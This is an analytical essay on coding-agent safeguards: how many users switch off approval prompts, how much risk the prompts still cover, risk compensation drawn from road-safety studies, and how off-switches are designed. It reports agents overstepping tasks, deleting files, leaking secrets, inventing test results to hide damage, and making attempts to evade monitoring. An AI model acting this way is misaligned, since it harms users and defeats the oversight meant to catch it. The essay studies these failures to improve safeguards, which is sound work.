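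A laboratory still can't reproduce months of routine work, but a study of breast cancer screening shows how researchers could test prompts during real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session.

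An employer could do the same with developers who had agreed to take part. Over several months, it would occasionally replace the text of a harmless prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, so approving it would do no damage. Later, the same developers would judge all of those commands in a single sitting. If they caught a command then but had approved it at work, they could recognize the danger but had overlooked it, whereas if they approved it both times, they probably couldn't judge it from the prompt.

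## Who switches the prompts off, and how much of the risk goes with them

A catch rate describes only the commands that reach a prompt, and in bypass mode hardly any do. If the developers who turn prompts off also run the most sessions or do the riskiest work, prompts protect a company less than the share of developers who leave them on would suggest.

### How often people opt out

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best record of how users develop the habit of switching prompts off. It covers Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests growing trust, but adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have been adjusting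 it to their preferences.

Users who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic published the study five months after the earliest of them could have signed up, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. If people who like automatic approval are more likely to become heavy users, the average rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

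In June 2026, Anthropic measured opting out in three other ways:

| Measure | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users, even if they did it only once |
| Had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, however narrow the rule |

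The 62 percent figure overstates how many people have given up on prompts, since it includes anyone who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test`. The allow rules are more worrying, because Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost anything. If these are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of only those who wrote rules, about a quarter of users have a broad rule. The share of users with any allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

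The 25 percent figure is the most useful of the three for estimating coverage. But it leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes as a substantial share of Claude Code activity. All three figures also date from before auto mode became the default, so they may not describe users at the end of 2026.

Developers sound more cautious in surveys. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60 percent of 1,100 respondents said they block agents from making unapproved system changes. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because more of the respondents used GitHub Copilot than Claude Code, and someone can protect system settings while letting an agent act freely inside a project. The survey also gives equal weight to people who run one session a week and people who run fifty.

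### From protected users to protected actions

Suppose a company has 80 light users who each run 5 sessions with prompts on, and 20 heavy users who each run 40 with prompts off. The light users account for 400 sessions and the heavy users for 800. The company can truthfully report that 80 percent of its users have prompts on, but prompts are on in only a third of all sessions.

Sessions also vary in how much the agent does. In Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. An agent can also hand parts of its work to other agents, called subagents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent used at least one subagent in 48 percent of Claude Code sessions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), subagents inherit bypass mode from the session that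 starts them, even if their own settings are stricter. One bypass session may therefore contain several agents working without prompts.

To get from sessions to coverage, we also need to know how dangerous each kind of session is. Let *s* be the share of sessions in bypass mode, and let *m* be the number of dangerous actions in a typical bypass session divided by the number in a typical session with prompts. Then:

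coverage = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *s* × *m*)

| Danger of a bypass session compared with one that has prompts (*m*) | Coverage in the example above (*s* = 67%) | Coverage at Claude Code's June share (*s* = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 80% | 96% |
| One-third | 60% | 90% |
| Equal | 33% | 75% |
| Three times | 14% | 50% |

In the example, the share of users protected equals the share of dangerous actions covered only if the heavy users' sessions are one-eighth as dangerous as everyone else's. At the June share, prompts could plausibly cover anywhere from half to nearly all of the dangerous actions. Even that range is optimistic, because it treats every session outside bypass mode as fully covered. If all sessions are equally dangerous, coverage would fall from 75 to 45 percent if broad allow rules let through 40 percent of the dangerous actions in the sessions outside bypass mode.

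Most agent actions can't do lasting damage in any mode. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build their own agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. How much of the risk the prompts cover therefore depends heavily on which sessions contain those few actions.

### Whether heavy users' sessions are more dangerous

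Heavy users probably leave their agents alone for longer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, uses activity data from Claude Code to measure how much of each turn the human was active. A turn is the stretch of work between one human input and the next. The human was active at most 30 percent of the time in 9 percent of ordinary turns and in 83 percent of the longest 0.1 percent of turns. Part of that difference follows from the definition, since an agent that works for an hour without input leaves the human a small share of the time. Some of the agents were also doing little, such as one that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

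People also supervise complex work less closely. In Anthropic's February study, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. A mistake in this work can disrupt a live system and affect a company's customers, while a bug in unfinished code usually can't. Anthropic doesn't report whether heavy users do more of this work, but they may well have the access it requires.

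However, heavy users may be more skilled. In its June study, Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise from the transcript. Sessions with users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success, such as passing tests or committed work, 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

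Those results are only weak evidence about safety. Anthropic rated expertise at the task in hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner, and so can someone who uses an agent all day. An agent can also leak a password during a successful session. Experts gave their agents more room to act, with each message setting off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices.

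Some people who turn off prompts use other protections. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5 percent of practitioners set limits in advance, such as folders the agent can't touch. One developer they interviewed relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. But 40.2 percent said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee who sometimes bypassed permissions described the approach as "just cross[ing] my fingers". Another found individual permission messages easy to understand but lost track of what the agent was doing once the prompts stopped.

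Backups and Git also leave gaps. Among the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks collected by Zhong and colleagues, 42 percent of those with a known location involved files outside the project, which the project's Git history does not cover. Backups cannot undo the leak of a password or key.

A bypass session on a developer's ordinary machine is probably more dangerous than a typical session with prompts, because it tends to run longer and contain more actions. A bypass session in a disposable container is probably much less dangerous. Nobody has published how many there are of each, so bypass sessions could be more or less dangerous on average than sessions with prompts.

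### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in, which doesn't necessarily mean they are abandoning oversight.

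That interpretation is reasonable, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The approval and interruption figures are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who turned prompts off are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Longer turns could also explain the rise, since each one gives the user more to object to. Suppose new users' turns contain 5 actions, as in novice sessions, and experienced users' turns contain 12, as in expert sessions. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less often per action, once every 133 actions compared with once every 100 for new users.

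Between August and December 2025, Anthropic employees' average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Baumann and colleagues provide an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, although they were early adopters of a new logging tool. The rate was similar whether the agent wrote all of the code or only some of it, so developers who delegate all of the coding don't seem to stop watching. However, Baumann and colleagues don't compare permission modes, and about 16 percent of their sessions come from a single project. Their data also leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, and many interruptions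 may have happened in those sessions.

Interruptions sometimes stop overreach. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the request. But the reasons people give are mostly about getting the work done. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. Anthropic doesn't list danger among the common reasons, though "excessive" may include some overreach.

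Timing is the bigger limitation. A user can interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. Users in the SWE-chat data also objected to the agent's finished work after about 46 percent of prompts. Those objections can catch bad code before it reaches customers, but they come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

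### What the 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, 205 of them from GitHub issues, where users describe software problems. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The full set covers 13 products, with 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

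Only 158 of the reports are incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 are weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. One report is a complaint that Claude Code kept asking for permission after a user had turned on bypass mode.

Among the incidents and exploits where the agent's actions are known, 44 percent involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39 percent deleting them and 17 percent leaking secrets. Where the agent's reaction is known, in 68 percent of cases it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11 percent it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. A user who has turned off prompts and relies on the agent to report problems could therefore easily miss the damage.

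The researchers also assigned causes, and a report could have several:

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions | 168 |
| The harness, the program around the model, failed to prevent the problem | 218 |
| The user's review of actions failed in some way | 105 |
| – Actions were approved automatically | 80 |
| – The prompt didn't show the action's effects | 31 |

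Automatic approval therefore contributed to 28 percent of the reports, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The two figures don't describe the same sessions, so their closeness doesn't show that bypass mode adds almost no risk. If they did, a bypass session would be only about 1.14 times as likely as any other to end up in a report, since (80 ÷ 210) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) is 1.14.

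But the two figures describe different things. The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover many products, while the 25 percent comes from one product in June 2026. The 80 cases are drawn from all 290 reports, including the 132 without confirmed harm, so automatic approval could have contributed to about half of the 158 confirmed incidents or to very few. The researchers recorded automatic approval only when it was a cause, so the other 210 reports may include sessions that ran without prompts but went wrong for another reason.

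The reports also depend on who chooses to complain, so the share that involve automatic approval can't show whether bypass mode is more dangerous. Suppose there are a million sessions, a quarter of them in bypass mode. If bypass sessions cause 75 incidents and the rest also cause 75, bypass mode is three times as dangerous per session. If bypass sessions cause 25 incidents and the rest cause 225, it is only a third as dangerous. In both cases, if users report 16 of the bypass incidents and 42 of the others, automatic approval appears in 28 percent of reports.

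It's unclear whether real reports overrepresent or underrepresent accidents that happen with the prompts off. Someone who used a flag with "dangerously" in its name may be too embarrassed to complain, or may not blame the vendor. But a drive wiped by an unsupervised agent also makes a good story, so users may be more likely to post about it on social media.

### The missing figure

To judge how much of the risk comes from users who switch the prompts off, researchers need the rate of harm per session in each mode, adjusted for the task and the user. No published study appears to have measured this. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode comes closest, but it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, and it includes no sessions in bypass mode.

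The adjustment matters because a simple comparison could point the wrong way. In this invented example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, and people use bypass mode mostly in disposable containers:

| | Bypass mode | Prompts on |
|---|---|---|
| In a container | 9 harmful sessions out of 9,000 | 1 out of 2,000 |
| On an ordinary machine | 20 out of 1,000 | 80 out of 8,000 |
| Total | 29 out of 10,000 | 81 out of 10,000 |

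Bypass mode doubles the risk in both settings, from 0.5 to 1 harmful session per 1,000 in a container and from 10 to 20 on an ordinary machine, even though it looks much safer overall. A developer deciding whether to turn off prompts on a particular machine needs the comparison within that machine's row. A company estimating its coverage also needs to know where its agents run.

Anthropic appears to have most of what it needs to do this. It knows which mode a session starts in, and it has used a model to grade the harm in flagged sessions. Its June study of expertise compared success rates among sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. It could compare harm across permission modes in the same way. If bypass sessions caused serious harm 3 times in 10,000 and sessions with prompts caused it once in 10,000, about 80,000 sessions in each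 mode would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, before any adjustment. The June study covered about 400,000 sessions.

Outside researchers could try the same with the public SWE-chat logs, if those record the permission mode. Transluce, an AI research group, searched the logs for misbehavior and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9 percent of sessions, according to Baumann and colleagues. But the logs leave out work that users abandoned, so they may miss some of the worst failures.

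Even a careful adjustment would miss things that only the user knows, such as whether a recent backup exists. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. Anthropic already shows some users a one-time offer to switch to auto mode. If it made that offer to a random half of the people who use bypass mode by default, and compared harm between the two halves, including people who declined, it could estimate how much switching protected those who accepted. To learn what prompts add, it would have to offer manual approval instead, and people who had already turned prompts off would probably refuse.

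## Whether having a safeguard makes users take more risks

A safeguard can change what people ask an agent to do. A developer who would normally keep an agent away from a live database might grant it access once an automatic reviewer is on, and the reviewer will miss some of the dangerous actions that result. Researchers call this tendency to take more risk because one feels protected "risk compensation". In the earlier formula for remaining harm, *k* is the resulting rise in dangerous actions.

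### How large the rise would have to be

Compensation cancels a safeguard completely when remaining harm equals H, the harm with no safeguard. That happens when (1 + *k*) × (1 − *cr*) = 1, where *c* is coverage and *r* is the catch rate. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = *cr* / (1 − *cr*)

The table applies this to catch rates from the experiments with approval prompts and auto mode. It assumes, for illustration, that the safeguard covers 75 percent of dangerous actions.

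| Safeguard and test | Catch rate | Rise that cancels it | Rise that cancels it if people take extra risks only while it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for shell commands, Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 11% | 16% |
| Prompts in plain sentences, Yan's participants | 59.6% | 81% | 148% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's planted commands | 89% | 200% | 809% |
| Auto mode, vague requests in AmPermBench | 30% | 29% | 43% |

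The last column uses the more realistic version of the formula, in which people who have switched the safeguard off don't feel protected by it. The break-even rise is then *r* / (1 − *r*) and doesn't depend on coverage.

Smaller rises in dangerous actions also matter more when the safeguard is weak. If dangerous actions rise by 5 percent everywhere, protection from shell prompts falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, while protection from auto mode, at its higher catch rate, falls only from 67 percent to 65 percent.

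### Peltzman's drivers and Wilde's target

The economist Sam Peltzman made risk compensation a policy question in 1975 with a paper on American car safety rules, which required equipment such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He used accident data from 1947 to 1972, projected death rates from the years before the rules, and concluded that the rules had not reduced the highway death rate. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that Peltzman also found more accidents that damaged property and a shift in the burden of accidents from drivers to pedestrians.

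In Peltzman's model, drivers give up some safety to drive faster or more aggressively. Padding makes a crash at any given speed less deadly, so drivers give up less safety by driving fast, and they choose to drive faster. The model doesn't determine how much faster. Drivers may offset only part of the added protection and end up both faster and safer than before.

Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on the projection, and others disputed it. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cites several studies in which belts and safer car designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham later extended the data to 1981 and, Vrolix reports, found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars.

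The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called risk homeostasis. He argued that people constantly compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept, and change their behavior until the two match. A safety device lowers perceived risk only until drivers adjust. On this theory, *k* eventually rises to the break-even point for every safeguard, and accidents fall permanently only if people become less willing to accept risk.

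Supporters of Wilde's theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are careful on unfamiliar roads. Critics add that Wilde doesn't explain how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. Without an independent measure, a supporter can explain any accident rate by saying that it matched the target.

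People who take more risks because they have a safeguard can still be safer than they were without it. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone in a mask, but this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Brakes are a good place to look for risk compensation because drivers can feel when their brakes work better. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, which helps a driver stay in control on a wet road. They had done well on test tracks, and one analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes.

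Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested Wilde's prediction that more careless driving would cancel this benefit. Taxi drivers in Munich received cars with or without anti-lock brakes at random, so cautious drivers couldn't choose the better brakes. The two groups had different types of crashes but did not differ in how often they crashed overall.

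Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence for full compensation, but the rise in risk it implies is small. If the brakes would have prevented 10 to 15 percent of crashes with unchanged driving, drivers would have cancelled that benefit by driving only 11 to 18 percent more dangerously. The 10 to 15 percent forecast was for severe crashes among German drivers in general, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much more risk the taxi drivers took.

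Drivers' difficulty using anti-lock brakes may be another cause of the equal crash rates. The British research organization TRL found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with the brakes. It suggested that many people couldn't get the full benefit of the system even when they understood it, possibly because they lacked the physical strength. If so, the brakes worked less well on the road than on the track, and drivers had less added safety to offset by taking more risks.

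American studies without random assignment show a similar pattern. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes studies in which an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the advantage of anti-lock brakes. Purdue News reports a study that followed drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, as new safety features spread. The researchers concluded that riskier driving was enough to cancel the "modest technological benefits" of airbags and anti-lock brakes. Because those benefits were modest, a slight change in behavior could cancel them.

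### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts are a harder case for the theory because they work so well. They prevent roughly 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash, so belted drivers would have to get into 67 to 100 percent more of these crashes to cancel the benefit.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested whether seat belts make drivers less careful, using data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. States adopted their laws at different times, which let them separate the effect of a law from nationwide changes such as safer cars. They also counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers less careful, pedestrian deaths should rise.

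Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. Higher use reduced deaths in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, a large benefit, though well below the government's estimate of 5,536.

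In their data, higher belt use was associated with more deaths in cars before they accounted for lasting differences between states. Drivers may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts look harmful. Comparing agent sessions with and without a sandbox has the same problem if developers turn the sandbox on for their riskiest work.

Some earlier studies did find risk compensation. Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham linked the weaker American seat belt laws to an 8.7 percent increase in pedestrian deaths. But if those laws raised belt use by only 11 percentage points, the newly belted drivers would have had to become about 80 percent more dangerous to pedestrians to produce that increase. Such a large change seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed.

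*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's results and added 22 years of data. Stronger seatbelt laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent, and most analyses showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, switching from a weaker to a stronger law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four analyses. Drivers may have taken more risks, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

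Some people may still take considerably more risks when they have a safeguard. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which people who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when a researcher asked them to wear one. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers who watched ordinary traffic there and in Nova Scotia found no such changes. The Dutch researchers deliberately chose people who refused to wear belts, and these drivers may not be typical.

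### When people are likely to compensate

In a 2000 lecture, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund described risk compensation as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He proposed that this is more likely when people notice the safeguard, it affects them (for example, by making them feel safer), they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are free to do so.

| Condition | Approval prompts | Sandbox | Automatic check |
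|---|---|---|---|
| People notice it | Yes, at every unfamiliar command | Mostly when it blocks something or they set it up themselves | Rarely, though they notice that prompts have stopped |
| It makes them feel safer | Perhaps, but it also reminds them of danger | Probably, since it sets a firm limit | Depends on how far they trust the reviewer |
| They gain by taking more risk | Little, because the agent still stops to wait for them | A lot, because the agent can work unattended | A lot, for the same reason |
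| They are free to take more risk | Yes, on their own machine | Yes, unless an employer controls access | Yes, unless an employer controls the settings |

Prompts are the most visible of the three safeguards, but they seem the least likely to encourage users to give the agent riskier jobs. They interrupt the work, so users save less time by giving the agent more to do. Prompts may even make *k* negative, because a developer who keeps seeing requests to delete files may decide to keep the agent away from anything important, much as Swedish drivers took more care when the roads felt unfamiliar.

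People have much more to gain with a sandbox or an automatic check. Willison's agent finished a job while he ate breakfast, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by citing the extra work its users complete. Both safeguards let people start longer jobs and run several at once, so agents attempt more actions of every kind, including dangerous ones.

The first condition has exceptions. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the researchers had presented the helmet only as a mount and it couldn't protect them from anything in the task. An automatic check might also affect users who rarely think about it. But taking risks in a laboratory task is very different from giving an agent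 the password to a live database.

Other researchers think people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful, partly because a driver gets immediate feedback from better brakes but not from an airbag. The Washington State study is evidence against this, since it found that people compensated for both. If the distinction holds for agents, a safeguard that blocks bad commands would encourage more risk than a backup, which only helps after a bad command has run.

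Fisher claims that bypass mode forces people to set up proper limits. This would be risk compensation in reverse, with people taking more care because they have less protection. The survey by Wu and colleagues is evidence against Fisher's claim.

### What agent users say and do

Many developers say they grant permission more readily when they feel protected. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, 81.3 percent when the agent's access had clear limits, and 55.1 percent when safeguards restricted risky actions. Three of the 18 developers interviewed for the same study said they paid less attention in controlled environments.

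Letting an agent take more risks in a disposable container may be good judgment, since a mistake there destroys only a copy. If a container makes nine in ten dangerous actions harmless and its owner responds by letting the agent attempt twice as many, harm still falls by 80 percent.

The same relaxed attitude is careless when the protection covers less than the user thinks. One developer gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. A user who stops reading prompts because of a sandbox could also approve a request to run a failed command outside it, where the sandbox offers no protection. The survey covered only whether people were more willing to grant permission, not how often they misjudged the limits of the protection.

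Yan's experiment provides behavioral evidence, though not about riskier jobs. Before supervising the simulated assistant, 35 people in one group each set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day.

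The people who had written rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that reviewed every action. The gap appeared for all seven kinds of overreach. For example, among people who received a request to read their private messages, 74 percent of the rule writers approved it, compared with 35 percent of the other group. One explanation is that writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

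The comparison isn't a clean randomized one, for three reasons:

- **Who saw each prompt.** Rule writers saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Ten of the 35 chose "never" for private data, so the people most opposed to that access never had the chance to refuse it and lower the approval rate.
- **Who joined each group.** Yan assigned early participants at random but later put all new recruits in the rule-writing group to increase its size.
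- **What differed between groups.** Rule writers had an extra task beforehand and answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, so the difference can't be put down to the rules alone.

The first problem doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the 245 overreaching actions in the rule-writing group, participants approved 133 when asked, and their rules automatically allowed 15 and blocked 31. Even if participants had been asked about those 46 and refused them all, they would have approved 54 percent overall, still well above 40 percent. Late recruitment doesn't explain the gap either. Among the participants Yan assigned at random, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action (95 percent confidence interval about 10 to 40 points).

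It is much less clear that a feeling of safety caused the difference. If the rules had reassured rule writers, they should have felt more in control, but ratings of control didn't differ reliably between the groups. Rule writers may instead have treated their own choice of "ask" as a sign that they were open to the action. Some also changed their minds. Rule writers approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they were prompted about but had earlier said the assistant should never take.

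Yan's result also affects a different part of the formula. The assistant attempted the same seven overreaching actions in every group, so *k* was zero by design. The catch rate still fell from 59.6 percent to 39.6 percent, with automatic blocks included. A second safeguard can therefore weaken the first even if users don't give the agent riskier work. Counting that drop in both *r* and *k* would exaggerate the damage.

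Neither Salerno and colleagues nor Yan measured whether a safeguard leads people to give agents more dangerous jobs. Researchers could test this directly by giving developers the same agent in a disposable copy of their usual environment and telling a random half that a reviewer would block dangerous actions. In fact, the reviewer would only record those actions, so the groups would differ only in how protected they felt. Researchers could then compare the jobs each group assigned, the credentials it shared and the dangerous actions its agents attempted.

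The small increase that matters for shell prompts would be the hardest to detect in such an experiment. Researchers would need about 1,400 dangerous attempts in the comparison group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 11 percent increase, even if every attempt were independent. They would need about 35 to have the same chance of detecting an 81 percent increase.

### How much compensation the theater argument needs

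At a catch rate of 13.6 percent and 75 percent coverage, shell prompts stop only a tenth of dangerous actions, so critics can call them weak even if people don't compensate by taking more risks. If people do compensate, an 11 percent rise in dangerous actions would cancel the prompts' benefit. A rise of that size is realistic, since Munich's taxi drivers may have compensated by about that much. But prompts give people little reason to take on riskier work, and nobody has shown that they produce such a rise.

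People are much less likely to dismiss prompts they understand. Yan's participants stopped enough overreach that dangerous actions would have to rise by 81 percent to cancel the benefit. The road studies provide little evidence of a rise that large across all users.

How much extra risk-taking would cancel a sandbox's protection depends on what the agent can still reach. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 42 percent of the file damage with a known location was outside the project. If a sandbox with 75 percent coverage stopped only that share of dangerous actions, a 46 percent rise in such actions would cancel its protection. A disposable container with no real files, passwords or network access could stop almost all dangerous actions, so they would have to quadruple to cancel its protection at the same coverage. People who add live credentials because the container seems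 safe also reduce the share of dangerous actions it stops.

An automatic check that stops 89 percent of dangerous actions would fail to reduce total harm only if the agent attempted three times as many of them. On vague requests like those in AmPermBench, a 29 percent rise would be enough, and an engineer could plausibly cause one by trusting the check to sort out "clean up the old jobs". A tripling could happen without any carelessness if a developer went from three hours of agent work a day to nine. Total harm would then return to its original level, but the agent would be doing three times as much work, at about a third of the original risk per job.

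## Whether a better-designed off switch changes the result

Companies can raise coverage without making a safeguard mandatory by changing how much the off switch disables, how much effort it takes to use, how long the change lasts, who may make it, and which protections remain. Researchers have barely studied these choices for agents, but Microsoft and carmakers have tried different versions of most of them.

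### How much the switch disables

People who turn on bypass mode may only want the agent to stop interrupting, but they also give it permission to do almost anything. A better switch would stop the interruptions without granting that permission. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode lets the agent read project files and use tools the user approved in advance, and refuses anything that would normally cause a prompt. Anthropic recommends it for locked-down scripts. Codex users can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode is also selective. It suspends an allow rule that covers all of Python but keeps one for `npm test`.

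In Windows Vista, User Account Control asked for approval before any change to the system, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. Users could either keep all of these prompts or turn them all off. Windows 7 added two settings in between. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the new default, under which Windows asked when a program tried to change the system but not when users changed Windows settings themselves.

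Before choosing that default, Microsoft showed every prompt to half of a group of testers and the reduced set to the other half. In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which lasted a day at most. They saw more than two in about 15 percent of sessions with every prompt and 4 percent with the reduced set. Malware infections didn't differ meaningfully between the groups, so the extra prompts apparently protected few people, if any. DeVaan doesn't give the number of testers or infections, and a small trial could easily miss a difference. But the result is plausible, because clever malware avoids the actions that cause a prompt.

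Microsoft also reduced the prompts that Windows itself triggered, which had made up about 40 percent of all prompts in Vista. Microsoft's *Windows 7 to “Nag” 29% Less than Vista* gives the company's forecast that Windows 7 would show 29 percent fewer prompts overall.

Agent makers can't copy the Windows 7 rule directly. Windows skipped the prompt for changes that users made by hand, but in a coding session the agent proposes every command. The nearest equivalent is to skip the prompt when the user specifically asked for the action, but automatic reviewers often misjudge whether a vague request covers the action.

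### How much effort it takes

Fathi, then in charge of core Windows development, wrote in *User Account Control* that the off switch for Vista's UAC prompts was "admittedly hard to find". The editor of *Maximum PC* magazine claimed that most users turned the prompts off almost immediately anyway. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) checked this against nine million sessions from late 2007. The prompts were on in 88 percent of consumer sessions, up from 84 percent.

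The hidden switch kept coverage high but didn't make people pay attention to the prompts. In one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13 percent of participants could explain in any detail why they had seen a Vista prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs that gave more relevant information, 83 percent could explain the prompt. For a safeguard that depends on the user's judgment, rewriting the prompt may do more good than hiding the switch.

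Keeping the prompts on did give software makers a reason to fix their programs. The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. Fathi attributes this to software makers rewriting programs that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. The share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent, partly because people install less software as a computer ages. If most users had switched the prompts off, software makers would have had less reason to fix their programs. Agent makers might likewise put less work into keeping agents inside the project folder if nobody saw a prompt when an agent left it.

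Cars provide a more direct test of effort. In 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, inspected nearly 2,400 vehicles at dealerships near Washington, DC. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports how many had each system on:

| System | Switched on |
|---|---|
| Front crash prevention | 96% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 87% |
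| Visual speed warning | 71% |
| Audible speed warning | 14% |

*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) compared lane systems that drivers could turn off with one button to ones that required a settings menu. The menu systems were 15 percent more likely to be on, after adjustment for manufacturer, age and other factors. For example, if 80 percent of drivers left a system on when it had a button, about 92 percent would leave it on when it had a menu.

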